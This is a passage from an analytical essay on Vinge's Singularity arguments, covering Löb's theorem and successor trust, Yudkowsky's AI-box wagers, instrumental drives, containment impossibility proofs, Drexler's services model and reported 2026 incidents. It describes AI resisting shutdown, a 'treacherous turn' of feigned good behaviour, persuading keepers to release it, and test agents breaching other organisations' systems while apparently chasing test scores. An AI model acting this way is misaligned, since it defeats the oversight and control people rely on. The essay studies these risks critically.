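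Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, went further and presented unpredictability as a formal impossibility result. The paper opens with quotations from Vinge and Yudkowsky, who agreed only in part. Vinge goes on in the quoted passage to conclude that the world will pass beyond our understanding, whereas *Vingean uncertainty* rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own. A proof that nobody can predict such a mind's exact moves would support the point they share but would not settle their disagreement.

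### What the chess example leaves out

Everybody knows what a chess player wants. Yudkowsky stated that the result of the game is predictable "because I know, and understand, Kasparov's goals".

A large advantage in ability no longer helps the forecaster who doesn't know what the stronger player wants. An opponent rated 800 points above you might be trying to win, or might be trying to lose to cheer you up. He can always lose if he wants to, because players can resign. If you think the two aims equally likely, his expected score is half of 0.99, or about 0.495, which is almost what you would expect from a player of your own strength. If the gap grows to 1,600 points, his expected score rises to 0.49995. The larger gap makes you more certain that he will get the result he wants, but it doesn't help you tell which result that is.

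Chess also involves a conflict, because one player's win is the other's loss. The drive to the airport has no loser, and a more skilful driver is better for the passenger. Whether a superhuman mind's success would be a loss for people depends on how far its aims conflict with theirs, and nothing in the world settles that in advance the way the rules of chess do for the players.

The reader of *Belief in Intelligence* who brought up the thermostat also pointed out that a spectator can tell from Kasparov's record that he can beat ordinary masters, without knowing how. A new superhuman mind would have no such record outside the tasks on which people had tested it, so the first forecasts about its power over the wider world would have to rest on argument.

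Narrow machines, at least, are also easier to predict in the wider world than within their specialty. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observed that a novice cannot imagine everything a top chess program might do on the board but can predict very well what it will do in the room, because it has no way to reach out and knock the pieces over. People can often predict the limits of a system's behaviour from the means it has to act, though this gets harder with every new means they give it.

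Some predictions may be possible even when a mind's goal is unknown. *Vingean uncertainty* describes people finding a giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carry power efficiently, and conclude that somebody very capable had built the machine, without knowing what it was for. Writers on AI risk used similar reasoning to argue that if nearly every ambitious goal takes energy and materials, a forecaster can expect a superhuman mind to gather them. How bad this would be for people depends on how much the mind would gather, and on whether anything in its goals would lead it to leave them their share.

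### Trusting a successor without foreseeing its choices

A machine that improves itself faces the same problem as its makers. It has to decide whether to hand control to a more intelligent version of itself, and it cannot list what that version will do.

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares worked on this at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which Yudkowsky had helped to found. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced their paper *Vingean Reflection*, named after this kind of reasoning about a more intelligent successor. By Vinge's Principle, an agent cannot work out the particular choices its successor will make, so it has to trust the successor on general grounds. Fallenstein and Soares argued that the usual theory of rational choice cannot describe such an agent, because an agent that maximises expected utility in the textbook sense knows every logical consequence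 of its beliefs and could compute its successor's choices exactly, without having to trust it.

They looked instead at agents that rely on proof. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) had modeled one in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. The agent has a default action for every situation, which might be to do nothing. A clever component that nobody fully trusts suggests alternatives, and it must supply a formal proof that each is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the default if the proof fails. Anyone who believes the proof system yields only true statements can rely on this agent to do no worse than its default.

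Suppose the suggestion is to rewrite the agent into a better version of the same design. The agent would like to reason that its successor will depart from its default only when it has a proof that the departure is good, that whatever the successor proves is true, and that its departures will therefore be good. The same argument persuaded the human designers to trust the design. It meets the requirement of Vinge's Principle because it doesn't refer to any particular action.

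The problem is the sentence "Whatever it proves is true." If the successor uses the same proof system, the agent has to prove within that system that the system can be trusted, and a theorem of the logician Martin Löb rules this out. Let *A* be any statement, such as "poisoning the reservoir is at least as good as doing nothing", and suppose the agent accepts the rule "if *A* is provable, then *A* is true."

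1. The agent constructs a sentence *S* that means "if *S* is provable, then *A* is true." Any system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic allows this kind of self-reference.
2. If *S* is provable, the agent can check the proof, so it can also prove that *S* is provable. Combining these two gives it a proof of *A*. So if *S* is provable, *A* is provable.
3. By the rule, if *A* is provable, it is true. So if *S* is provable, *A* is true.
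4. But that is *S*. The agent has just proved it.
5. Since *S* is provable, *A* follows from step 3.

This does not depend on the content of *A*, so an agent that fully trusts its own proof system can "prove" that every action, including the poisonous ones, is at least as good as its default. An agent that withholds this trust is consistent but cannot approve even an obviously harmless rewrite. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had described this second failure in 2013 and named it the Löbian obstacle.

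Fallenstein and Soares showed how an agent can trust its future self too much. Their agent wants a button to be pressed and does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that waiting is safe, because its future self will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. It reasons the same way at every later moment, so the button is never pressed. They called this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ordinary set theory for its proofs avoids the paradox. Because it cannot trust its future self, it cannot prove that its future self will act, so it presses the button immediately.

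The simplest repair is a series of proof systems arranged in levels, each able to prove that the one below it is sound. An agent that starts on the seventh level can approve a successor on the sixth, and so on down, which allows seven rewrites. Each successor also reasons with a weaker system than its parent, which is odd for an agent meant to become more intelligent.

A better result builds the tower upwards, so that the rewrites never have to stop. But each system can prove the next reliable only for statements that something holds at every moment, and only if it can be checked moment by moment. "Up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world" is of this type when the environment is computable. Such statements cover much of what people would most want to know.

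Progress after that was slow. In *Vingean Reflection*, a list of open problems, a participant in a later MIRI workshop reported that the existing solutions handled both standard examples, which made it hard to see why they were still unsatisfactory. *Embedded Agency* (2019) noted that the results covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for an acceptable outcome instead of the best one. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) found that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, on which much of game theory and computer science relies, become inconsistent when agents use them to reason about themselves, and it proposed two that do not. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats Löb's theorem as ruling out full certification of a redesigned successor, and aims instead for approximate trust over a limited period.

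It is unclear how much this matters for real machines. People trust their own future judgement every day without proving anything, and engineers train today's AI systems, so these have no proof system for Löb's theorem to restrict. MIRI conceded that real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defended the work as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. Fallenstein and Soares also had some evidence that the problem extends beyond formal logic, because a system that used probabilities instead of proofs ran into almost the same procrastination paradox.

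Löb's theorem removes one kind of assurance that the result of self-improvement will be good, but it does not prevent self-improvement. An agent that demands no proof can still rewrite itself any number of times, and a company can keep releasing new systems as long as nothing bad happens when it tests them. The loss of assurance affects a careful agent more than a careless one.

### Vinge's views after 1998

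Vinge took little part in this work, although it bears his name. His later writing dealt more with how fast the change would come and what would happen if it never came.

In remarks he added to his essay in 2003, Vinge wrote that the value of planning depends on whether the takeoff is hard or soft. He returned to the race between two countries that he had described in 1998, which he thought might end with "all human control and judgment surrendered to some very destructive goals". A soft takeoff would leave room for "thoughtful experimentation". Superhuman minds would be no easier to predict in a slow transition, but people could check their forecasts at each stage before reaching the next. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he said that a soft takeoff would take years and that people might disagree about when it had begun and ended.

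In *Signs of the singularity*, written for the IEEE's magazine *Spectrum*, Vinge (2008) gave two reasons to take a hard takeoff seriously, and Gizmodo reproduced them. One was the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm, which spread across the Internet in 2003. The other was the comparison with the rise of humankind that he had made in 1993. Neither reason is very strong. A worm copies itself onto computers that already exist, so it shows that software can spread in minutes, but not that it can become more intelligent that quickly. Early humans did outpace other animals, but they still needed many thousands of years to get from stone tools to cities.

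Vinge's fullest later statement is *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), a talk to an audience interested in the next ten thousand years. He began with nearly the strongest form of the claim, that events after the Singularity were "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm", which made long-term thinking impractical almost by definition. He spent the rest of the talk on futures in which planning would still be useful.

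One plausible reason the Singularity might not happen, which Vinge had added to his essay in 2003, was that nobody would learn to write the software. Larger and larger projects would collapse, until buyers lost interest in better hardware that no one could exploit and manufacturers slowed down. Moore's law would then fail without reaching a physical limit. Vinge called this the Age of Failed Dreams, and pictured elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their retirement homes asking where the Singularity was. The first symptom he listed was that software would remain the province of software engineering, but the turn to trained neural networks already counts against this.

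If humanity survived the century without a Singularity, Vinge saw three broad possibilities, which were a return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, a golden age with a smaller and richer population, or a long cycle of disasters and recoveries. He found the cycle much more plausible than the golden age. He said people could not estimate the risks well because they had only one history to learn from. Doctors learned about diet and exercise by following thousands of people for decades, but humanity could compare histories in a similar way only if it had many separate settlements in space. The lack of evidence is an even greater problem for predicting the Singularity itself, since it has never happened.

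In the talk, Vinge still regarded the Singularity as "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future", and Vinge (2010) repeated this at a conference on applied AI, where he also kept his dates of 2005 to 2030. Taken literally, the phrase means that the Singularity would not be a catastrophe. Vinge could not know that if the later world was as unimaginable to him as opera is to a flatworm, and in 1993 he had listed human extinction among the possible outcomes. He probably meant that he expected the Singularity unless a nuclear war or some other disaster stopped progress first. On that reading, he was ranking possible near futures by likelihood and left open what the Singularity would do to people. The phrase also gives no probability for the disasters, so it is compatible with thinking them more likely than the Singularity.

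### From an unknown goal to a known ending

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the endpoint of the path to superintelligence can be predicted, even though the path itself cannot. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

This looks like the chess forecast, in which the result can be predicted confidently without knowing the moves. But a chess player's goal is known, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know what a superintelligence would want. They therefore have to explain how the outcome can be predicted without knowing the goal.

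A change to the airport example shows how that could work. Suppose the driver is a stranger who drives superbly and whose destination you cannot discover. You don't know where you will end up, but you can be fairly sure it won't be the airport, because the city contains thousands of other places. Human survival also requires specific conditions. People need air, water, food and a tolerable temperature, and a mind that rearranged the world for reasons unrelated to people would leave all of these intact only by luck. If so, a forecaster who doesn't know the mind's goal can still be alarmed about the result.

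How likely a stranger is to drive you to the airport depends on how he came to be driving you. If you got into a passing car at random, the airport is an unlikely destination. If you hailed a taxi and asked for the airport, it is a very likely one, even though you know no more about what the driver is thinking. AI developers train their systems to do what people ask, so the systems' goals are not drawn at random from all possible goals. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that training does not reliably produce the goals that the trainers intend. A system may learn a different goal that leads to the same behaviour in training, and its developers would discover the difference only when it had more room to act. It would be like a taxi driver who took passengers where they asked only because he wanted the fares, and who might stop doing so once he no longer needed the money.

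Critics have replied that deep uncertainty about a new kind of mind does not justify confidence in catastrophe. They are right logically, since someone who doesn't know a mind's goals should spread their expectations over many outcomes and needs a further reason to put nearly all of them on one. But Yudkowsky and Soares give further reasons, so the reply cannot settle the matter unless the critic also disputes those. The dispute is then about whether training produces roughly the intended goals or only the intended behaviour, and whether a slightly wrong goal would be slightly bad for people or fatal. It is also about whether people would notice the error while they could still correct it, and whether one system would get so far ahead that nothing else could check it. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares on all four questions should be close to their conclusion, but doubt about even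 one of their answers should make that person much less confident.

The estimated chance of catastrophe depends on which outcome is assumed to require several conditions. If catastrophe requires four things to be true, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe is about 66%. If survival instead requires four things to go right, with the same 90% chances, the chance of catastrophe is about 34%. Either side can therefore make the other's conclusion look unlikely by choosing which conditions to list. Before multiplying, the two sides would need to agree on whether it is catastrophe or survival that requires several things to happen. Most of their disagreement is about this, and the unpredictability of a smarter mind's actions does not settle it.

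### Fear, hope or neither

Vinge claimed that people living before the Singularity cannot tell how good or bad it will be for them. If this is true and nobody has any evidence either way, giving every outcome an equal chance produces odds that depend on how the outcomes are divided, even though the evidence stays the same. With two outcomes, survival and extinction, each gets 50%. If extinction is divided into death by attack, death by neglect and death by accident, its chance rises to 75%. If survival is divided instead, into lives as masters, as equals and as pets, the chance of extinction falls to 25%.

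Ignorance alone supports neither fear nor hope. Either one has to rest on some knowledge. Reasons for fear include the narrow range of conditions in which people can live and the record of what humans have done to other animals. Reasons for hope include the developers' power to choose what they train and their strong interest in staying alive. People often say "nobody can know" as if it supported their own side, but if the claim is true, it is a reason to dismiss both the pessimist's warnings and the optimist's reassurances.

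Not knowing the outcome can still be a reason for caution when a mistake would be permanent. If people delay building a superhuman mind that turns out to be benign, they lose only the benefits they would have had sooner, though these may include the lives of those who died in the meantime. If they build one that is not benign, they may not get a second attempt. This argument rests on the stakes and holds for a wide range of probabilities of disaster, but it weakens as the probability approaches zero, because the losses from delay do not shrink with it.

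The argument also assumes that people would learn something useful during the delay, such as how to identify a system's goals or whether training instils the intended ones. On the strongest reading of Vinge's claim, nothing learned before the Singularity would apply to the world after it, so a ten-year delay would postpone the outcome without making it any more predictable.

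## The dispute over confinement from 2002 to 2026

In his 1993 argument against confining a superhuman mind, Vinge assumed that its keepers would give in and that it would want to get out. In 2002 Yudkowsky began testing the first assumption with a series of bets, and later writers looked for reasons to believe the second.

### Yudkowsky's AI-box wagers

People repeatedly suggested to Yudkowsky that an AI could be kept in sealed hardware with a single channel to its programmers. He replied that a superhuman AI would persuade the programmers to release it, and that better hardware would not help because "humans are not secure." When people told him they could simply say no, he offered to test that by playing the AI himself.

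Yudkowsky published the set-up and the names of his first two opponents. He played an imaginary AI, and his opponent played the gatekeeper, who alone could release it. They talked in a private text channel for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper if he did not release the AI. Nathan Russell played for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 in July, and both released the AI.

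After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down a protocol and said he had already followed its rules for the AI player. The AI player may not offer the gatekeeper money or any other benefit outside the game. The gatekeeper must keep talking but may be as stubborn or illogical as he likes. The AI player decides the result of any test within the game, so a gatekeeper who demands and receives a cure for cancer cannot then claim that it killed the patients. Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree.

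People then began to offer larger stakes, and the gatekeeper was now the one who would pay, owing thousands of dollars if he opened the box. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reported that he had played three more games, winning the first and losing the other two. He stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. He disclosed only that his method involved no clever trick and that he "just did it the hard way".

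The wagers are good evidence against one narrow claim, a person's prediction that no words could make him open the box. One game can refute that prediction, and Russell and McFadzean apparently learned that their own predictions were wrong.

Five games are too few to show how often people would give way, since three successes in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. They are also too few to show whether higher stakes protected the gatekeepers. Yudkowsky won both low-stakes games and only one of the three high-stakes games, but if stakes made no difference, three wins in five would include both low-stakes games 30% of the time. He also played the AI every time, so the results may depend more on him than on the gatekeepers.

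Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret so that critics could not read them and claim they would have resisted. This is a fair worry, but secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether the same approach would work on an engineer guarding a dangerous machine, with colleagues and a job to lose. Hal Finney suggested a compromise: outsiders would question the gatekeeper in public beforehand and try to strengthen his resolve. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

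It is also unclear from five games whether a real superhuman AI would succeed more or less often than Yudkowsky did. It would be more persuasive than he was and would have much longer than two hours, but his gatekeepers knew that there was no AI and that nothing terrible would happen if they gave in.

The rules also exclude the escape that Vinge described. His keepers follow some useful advice from the AI and release it as a side effect, without ever deciding to. In the games, the gatekeeper must knowingly decide to release the AI, so the AI player does not win even if the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint that a real AI could obviously use to get loose. The games therefore tested whether a keeper can refuse a request for release, which Vinge's AI might never make. Yudkowsky proposed a variant in which a third person would judge whether the gatekeeper had accepted a gift that would let a real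 AI escape, but said he had no time to run it.

### Why a machine might resist control

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained why a machine might resist control even without a human dislike of captivity. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) claimed that an AI with a harmless goal could still behave harmfully. His example was a robot that wants only to play chess. The robot cannot play if somebody turns it off, so if it can foresee this and act on it, it will prefer to stay on, even if it has no fear of death.

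Omohundro (2016) condensed the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* and reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood it. Some people at his lectures had stood up and shouted at him.

Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. He thought nearly all advanced systems would also protect their goals from change, because a later version with different goals would not pursue the present ones. He expected them to gather space, energy and matter too, because these help with almost any goal. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a conference talk whose transcript he approved, Omohundro (2009) added that an intelligent system would treat any barrier to its goals as a problem to solve. This is a reason to distrust built-in rules even when builders do not compete.

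The strength of a machine's reason to resist shutdown depends on its goal. Suppose a machine values every game of chess equally and expects to play *N* more games if it stays on. If resisting has a probability *p* of success and means giving up *c* games, it is worthwhile when *pN* is greater than *c*. A machine that expects to play a million more games would give up almost a thousand of them for a one-in-a-thousand chance of staying on. A machine whose only goal is to finish its current game has *N* = 1, so it would give up at most one game and has little reason to resist, however intelligent it is.

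Bostrom developed the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He held that a mind at any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, nearly the opposite of what Yudkowsky had believed in 1998. He also argued that minds with very different final goals would tend to share some intermediate ones, such as surviving, keeping their goals and acquiring resources. He had already noted that a program able to copy itself need not care about any particular copy, as long as something continued to pursue its goals.

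In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thought that this argument moved too quickly from what would be useful to an agent to what the agent would try to get. He observed that a billion dollars would help him, but that he is not at all likely to spend his life pursuing it. Similarly, a machine whose only goal is to bring you milk as soon as possible should not stop to develop advanced technology, because that would delay the milk.

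To test Bostrom's claim, Gallow imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and used decision theory to see what she would probably do. A simple symmetry explains why random desires often predict so little. Let *D*(*w*) be how much Sia likes a possible outcome *w*. Her preference between two acts, *A* and *B*, then depends on the sign of

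Σ [P(*w* given *A*) − P(*w* given *B*)] × *D*(*w*), added up over all the outcomes.

If every like becomes an equally strong dislike, *D* and the total both change sign. So for every Sia who prefers *A*, a mirror-image Sia prefers *B*. If the two are equally likely, Sia chooses each act half the time, even when *A* is surviving and *B* is not.

Gallow did find that Sia is more likely than chance to make choices that preserve her desires, leave less to luck or give her more choices later on. He found no such bias towards survival or resources, and concluded that his results support Bostrom's fears only weakly.

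For a confined mind, though, the tendency towards having more choices could matter a good deal. Suppose a mind could bring about any of three outcomes from inside its box and any of nine others from outside, and each of the twelve is equally likely to be its favourite. If leaving has no downside, there is a three in four chance that the mind will want to leave. This bias shrinks if leaving is risky, and Gallow warned that having more choices is not the same as having more power. The example still gives some reason to expect that a mind about which people know nothing would want to be released.

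Gallow accepted the assumption of random desires for the sake of argument, but the goals of real systems come from training. Companies have good commercial reasons to build machines that pursue long projects and get past obstacles, and such machines have a large *N*. The motive Vinge assumed therefore seems plausible for some machines that people are likely to want, but much less plausible for one that only has to answer a question and stop.

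### Chalmers and Bostrom on isolation

The philosopher David Chalmers at first had more hope for isolation than Vinge did. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a report of one of his talks, describes a plan to create AI inside a simulated world with no outside input and no "red pills", which let people leave a simulation in the film *The Matrix*. Developers would go slowly and let superhuman minds arise inside the simulated world. Chalmers called this the safest route.

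A year later he thought a truly leakproof arrangement was impossible, or at least pointless. His article drew 26 commentaries, which Chalmers answered in *The Singularity*. The reasoning about isolation went roughly like this:

1. A simulated world is of no use to people unless it affects them in some way.
2. Even watching it is an effect, since what the watchers see can change what they do.
3. A mind that can talk to the watchers can tell them how much good it would do outside, for example by curing diseases.
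4. A mind that cannot talk to them but knows human writing can work out how people think, and behave in ways that will make the watchers let it out.
5. To prevent this, the watchers must also keep information about themselves from getting in, and even the design of the simulated world may contain hints.

Chalmers concluded that a mind far beyond human ability would almost certainly escape confinement if it wanted to. He still recommended isolating earlier and weaker systems, because people could observe them for a while without giving them any control over the world.

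The fourth and fifth steps go further than Vinge, who mentioned the prisoner's limited access to data but did not say why the keepers should care what it learned. Current AI systems fail the fifth condition before anyone confines them, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing.

Chalmers also pointed out that whoever runs the simulation can slow it down, which takes away the prisoner's extra time to plan. Vinge's keepers seem to have overlooked this option. Chalmers thought that people might have no right to switch off conscious minds but could slow them down and study them at leisure. However, a slowed machine also produces its answers slowly, and keepers with rivals may not want to wait.

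Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in 2014. He divided control methods into those that limit what a machine can do and those that shape its motives. The first group includes boxes, rewards that people control, deliberately weak hardware and tripwires that shut the machine down. According to *Superintelligence 20*, a reading group's summary of part of his book, he regarded limits on ability as a short-term measure because people will at some point have to choose a machine's motives. Betz (2017) mapped the book's argument in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* and gave Bostrom's reason, that a superintelligence would probably see ways to act on the world that people do not.

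The value of a temporary box depends on what people can learn before it fails. They can watch how the mind inside behaves, but Bostrom warned that a mind with bad goals might behave well while it was weak and pursue those goals once it was strong enough, a change he called the "treacherous turn". If the mind understands that behaving well will get it released, its good behaviour reveals little about its goals. More capable machines are more likely to understand this and are also harder to confine, so observation becomes less reliable as the box gets weaker.

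### An impossibility proof and its limits

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues tried to replace these informal doubts with mathematics in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021). They called a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that its program will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. This strategy screens programs rather than isolating the machine. It needs a checker, Harm(*R*, *D*), that can correctly determine in finite time whether any program *R*, run on any input *D*, will harm humans.

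The proof depends on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no general method can solve it. Suppose a checker called Halt always gave the right answer. Someone could then write a second program that takes the text of any program, uses Halt to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. When given its own text, the second program would stop if it runs forever and run forever if it stops. This is a contradiction, so Halt cannot exist.

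Alfonseca and colleagues then show that a perfect harm-checker would do the work of Halt:

1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
2. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, in isolation from the world, and then runs a routine that harms humans.
3. If *T* stops, the new program reaches the harmful routine. If *T* runs forever, it never does.
4. The new program is therefore harmful exactly when *T* stops.
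5. A checker that could always tell whether the new program is harmful would also reveal whether *T* stops, for every *T* and *I*.
6. No method can do that, so no such checker exists.

The proof is correct, but it covers less than the title suggests. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) also considers powerful AI uncontainable, but objects that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs". Keepers need to judge only the program in front of them, not every possible program, and particular programs can be easy to judge. For example, a program that prints one word and stops clearly will not destroy the world.

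Alfonseca and colleagues try to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligent machine can imitate any other program. If so, no checker can correctly determine for every possible input whether that machine will cause harm. But they quote Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber is "in effect a universal machine". By the same argument, no checker could predict for every possible set of instructions whether an accountant will cause harm. People still employ accountants because they do not give them every possible set of instructions and do not require certainty that they will cause no harm.

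The result also changes when the demands on the checker change:

| What the checker has to do | Possible? |
|---|---|
| Judge every program and input correctly, always finishing | No |
| Judge one particular program on one particular input | Sometimes, depending on the program |
| Judge whether a program causes harm within a fixed number of steps | In principle, given a perfect simulation of the program and its surroundings |
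| Never let a harmful program run, but sometimes block a harmless one | Yes, since it could block everything |

The last row matters most for Vinge's argument. Keepers could run only programs that someone has proved safe. They would lose many harmless and useful programs, but the impossibility proof does not exclude this approach. It rules out only a checker that never allows a harmful program and never blocks a harmless one. Vinge's trade-off between safety and usefulness therefore still holds, and the mathematics does not determine how much usefulness the keepers would have to give up.

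Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricted programs, which engineers already verify for jobs such as scheduling trains. They rejected this approach for superintelligence because a machine that helps with epidemics or poverty must take in the state of the world, which is too complicated for current verification methods. This practical objection is reasonable, but it no longer relies on the theorem.

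Their own example, the "busy beaver", shows that particular cases can be solved even though the general problem cannot. A busy beaver is a tiny program that writes as many marks as possible on a blank tape before stopping. No general method can identify busy beavers, and in 2016 they reported that about 40 five-state programs had still not been proved to run forever. The best candidate stopped after 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases by examining the programs themselves, and proved that no five-state program that stops takes longer.

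The halting problem is solvable in principle for real computers because their memory is limited. A closed machine with finite memory must eventually stop or repeat an earlier state. Some readers find this reassuring, but the number of possible states of one gigabyte of memory has about 2.4 billion digits, so nobody could wait for a repeat.

The authors conceded that people run billions of programs every day without proof that any of them is safe, yet are confident "for all practical purposes" that none will start a nuclear war. They doubted that the same confidence would be reasonable with a superintelligence. They may be right, but the proof applies equally to ordinary programs such as spreadsheets, so support for their doubt would have to come from arguments like those of Omohundro and Bostrom about what a superintelligence would do.

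### Drexler's alternative to a prisoner

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argued that people could have superhuman AI without building a single agent that needs confining. Instead, they would have a growing collection of services. One might translate documents, another design a circuit and a third look for faults in the design. Each would receive a task, work on it with limited time and resources, and return a result. Some services would help engineers build better services, so the technology could improve quickly even though no individual system was working to improve itself.

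This removes the main reason to resist control. A translation service needs to know a lot about the world, but it has no project that would be disrupted if somebody turned it off after the last page. In terms of the chess example, its *N* is very small.

Drexler also addressed the problem of dangerous advice, arguing that engineers can choose to train a system to give correct answers rather than to get its answers accepted. They could also compare proposals from several systems with different training, and reward other systems for finding mistakes. The systems could then deceive people only by coordinating, and he thought that people could make this difficult by keeping the systems different and limiting communication between them. *The Open Agency Model* (2023) describes an arrangement in which some systems propose plans, others criticise them, and people choose among the plans before anything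 acts.

Alfonseca and colleagues dismissed restricted programs because, they argued, the largest problems need a machine with few restrictions. With his proposal, Drexler in effect replies that people can divide a large problem into restricted tasks.

The weakness is that somebody has to divide the problem and combine the results. People who do this can notice when a plan is going wrong, but they are slow and expensive, and a company that uses a machine instead will finish sooner. The combined system may then pursue a long project without supervision and have much the same reasons to resist interruption as a single agent. Chalmers had raised a related doubt in 2010. He thought systems without goals of their own could be a useful first step, but that people would eventually build autonomous ones as well.

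By 2026 the leading laboratories were building and selling general-purpose agents that work for hours at a time. This counts against Drexler's view that such agents would offer little of value beyond what services could. It leaves open his claim that people could get most of the benefits from narrower systems, since many of these agents still work on tasks set by people and stop when those are done.

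### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents being tested had exceeded their intended limits and broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's cases occurred during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In OpenAI's case, hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had acted together.

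These failures were more ordinary than the escape Vinge imagined. People made mistakes in setting up or monitoring the limits, and a system does not have to be superhuman to exploit them. Any estimate of how well confinement works should therefore include operator error, which neither Vinge's thought experiment nor the halting proof covers.

The agents were not minds of the kind Vinge described, and the incidents do not show whether a carefully built box would hold such a mind. They provide slightly more evidence about motive. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the OpenAI case in August and judged that the agents had mainly been trying to understand how the test would score them. If METR's interpretation of this one incident is right, the agents crossed the limits to pursue their task, much as one would expect from Omohundro's argument, rather than because they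 wanted to be free.

The same case raises doubts about Drexler's safeguards, which depend on keeping systems from coordinating. However, the agents worked for the same laboratory on the same kind of test, and Drexler had proposed comparing systems deliberately trained in different ways.

### Competition in practice

Vinge expected human rivalry to favour machines without strict safety rules, and many people who would have to make the decisions seem to have agreed. When Chalmers discussed superhuman AI at the US military academy at West Point, the cadets and staff mostly thought that the United States would not prevent its development, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to develop it first.

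The clearest support from 2026 came from Anthropic, a company that had made safety central to its reputation. In February it rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is nearly the mechanism Vinge described, since the company made its willingness to wait for safeguards depend on what its rivals were doing, without claiming that the safeguards had become unnecessary.

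The way companies sell their models fits Vinge's argument less well. Anthropic offers one model with two levels of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI similarly limits the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, while the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Vinge was right that safety rules can make a machine less useful, since otherwise nobody would want the version with fewer of them. But he expected restricted machines to lose out to less restricted ones, and companies now sell the restricted versions to the general public. Most customers have no use for the forbidden abilities, so the restrictions barely affect them.

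These restrictions mostly concern what customers can ask a model to do. They are weaker evidence about rules that would limit a machine's own power to act, because such rules might reduce the speed and independence that nearly every customer wants.

OpenAI's conduct in August and September is harder to reconcile with Vinge's claim. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of the company's latest models. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. In late September it paused further training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters then carried a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Meanwhile Anthropic launched a new model and Google announced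 one, so OpenAI was accepting delays as its rivals moved ahead.

A company can therefore stop for safety reasons during a race, contrary to a strong version of the competition argument. But OpenAI stopped after its own agents had caused trouble, and the completed pause lasted only weeks. A product that ignores its authorised limits is also a poor product, so shelving it may have served the company's commercial interests. A better test would be whether a company held back a model that customers wanted and that behaved well in every trial, because it could not verify the model's goals. None of the 2026 cases clearly meets this test.

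Public calls to slow down came in September. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to the evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

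The evaluators were the only measure Amodei committed Anthropic to adopting on its own. Slowing down would depend on agreement with others, which makes sense if he accepted that a company that slows down alone may fall behind. His proposal shares Vinge's premise about rivalry but not the conclusion that nobody can do anything about it, since companies that could rely on one another to slow down would lose much of their reason to race.

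## Intelligence amplification from the 1993 proposal to 2026

If people can neither confine superhuman machines nor agree to do without them, they might become more intelligent themselves, which Vinge called intelligence amplification (IA). He thought IA was "very likely" a much easier road to superhuman ability than AI alone, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved." Someone improving a person starts with a working mind, so they don't have to work out what a mind is before building one. He also thought IA was already under way, mostly unrecognised by its developers, since every better way of finding or sharing information adds a little to natural intelligence. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test.

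A working mind may still be hard to improve. In a 2008 book chapter, Yudkowsky compared improving one to building a jumbo jet by enlarging a bird. The bird already flies, but nobody designed it for modification, and each change would have to leave it alive and flying. Vinge's argument is stronger for tools that people use than for changes to the brain, because a better tool leaves the mind as it is.

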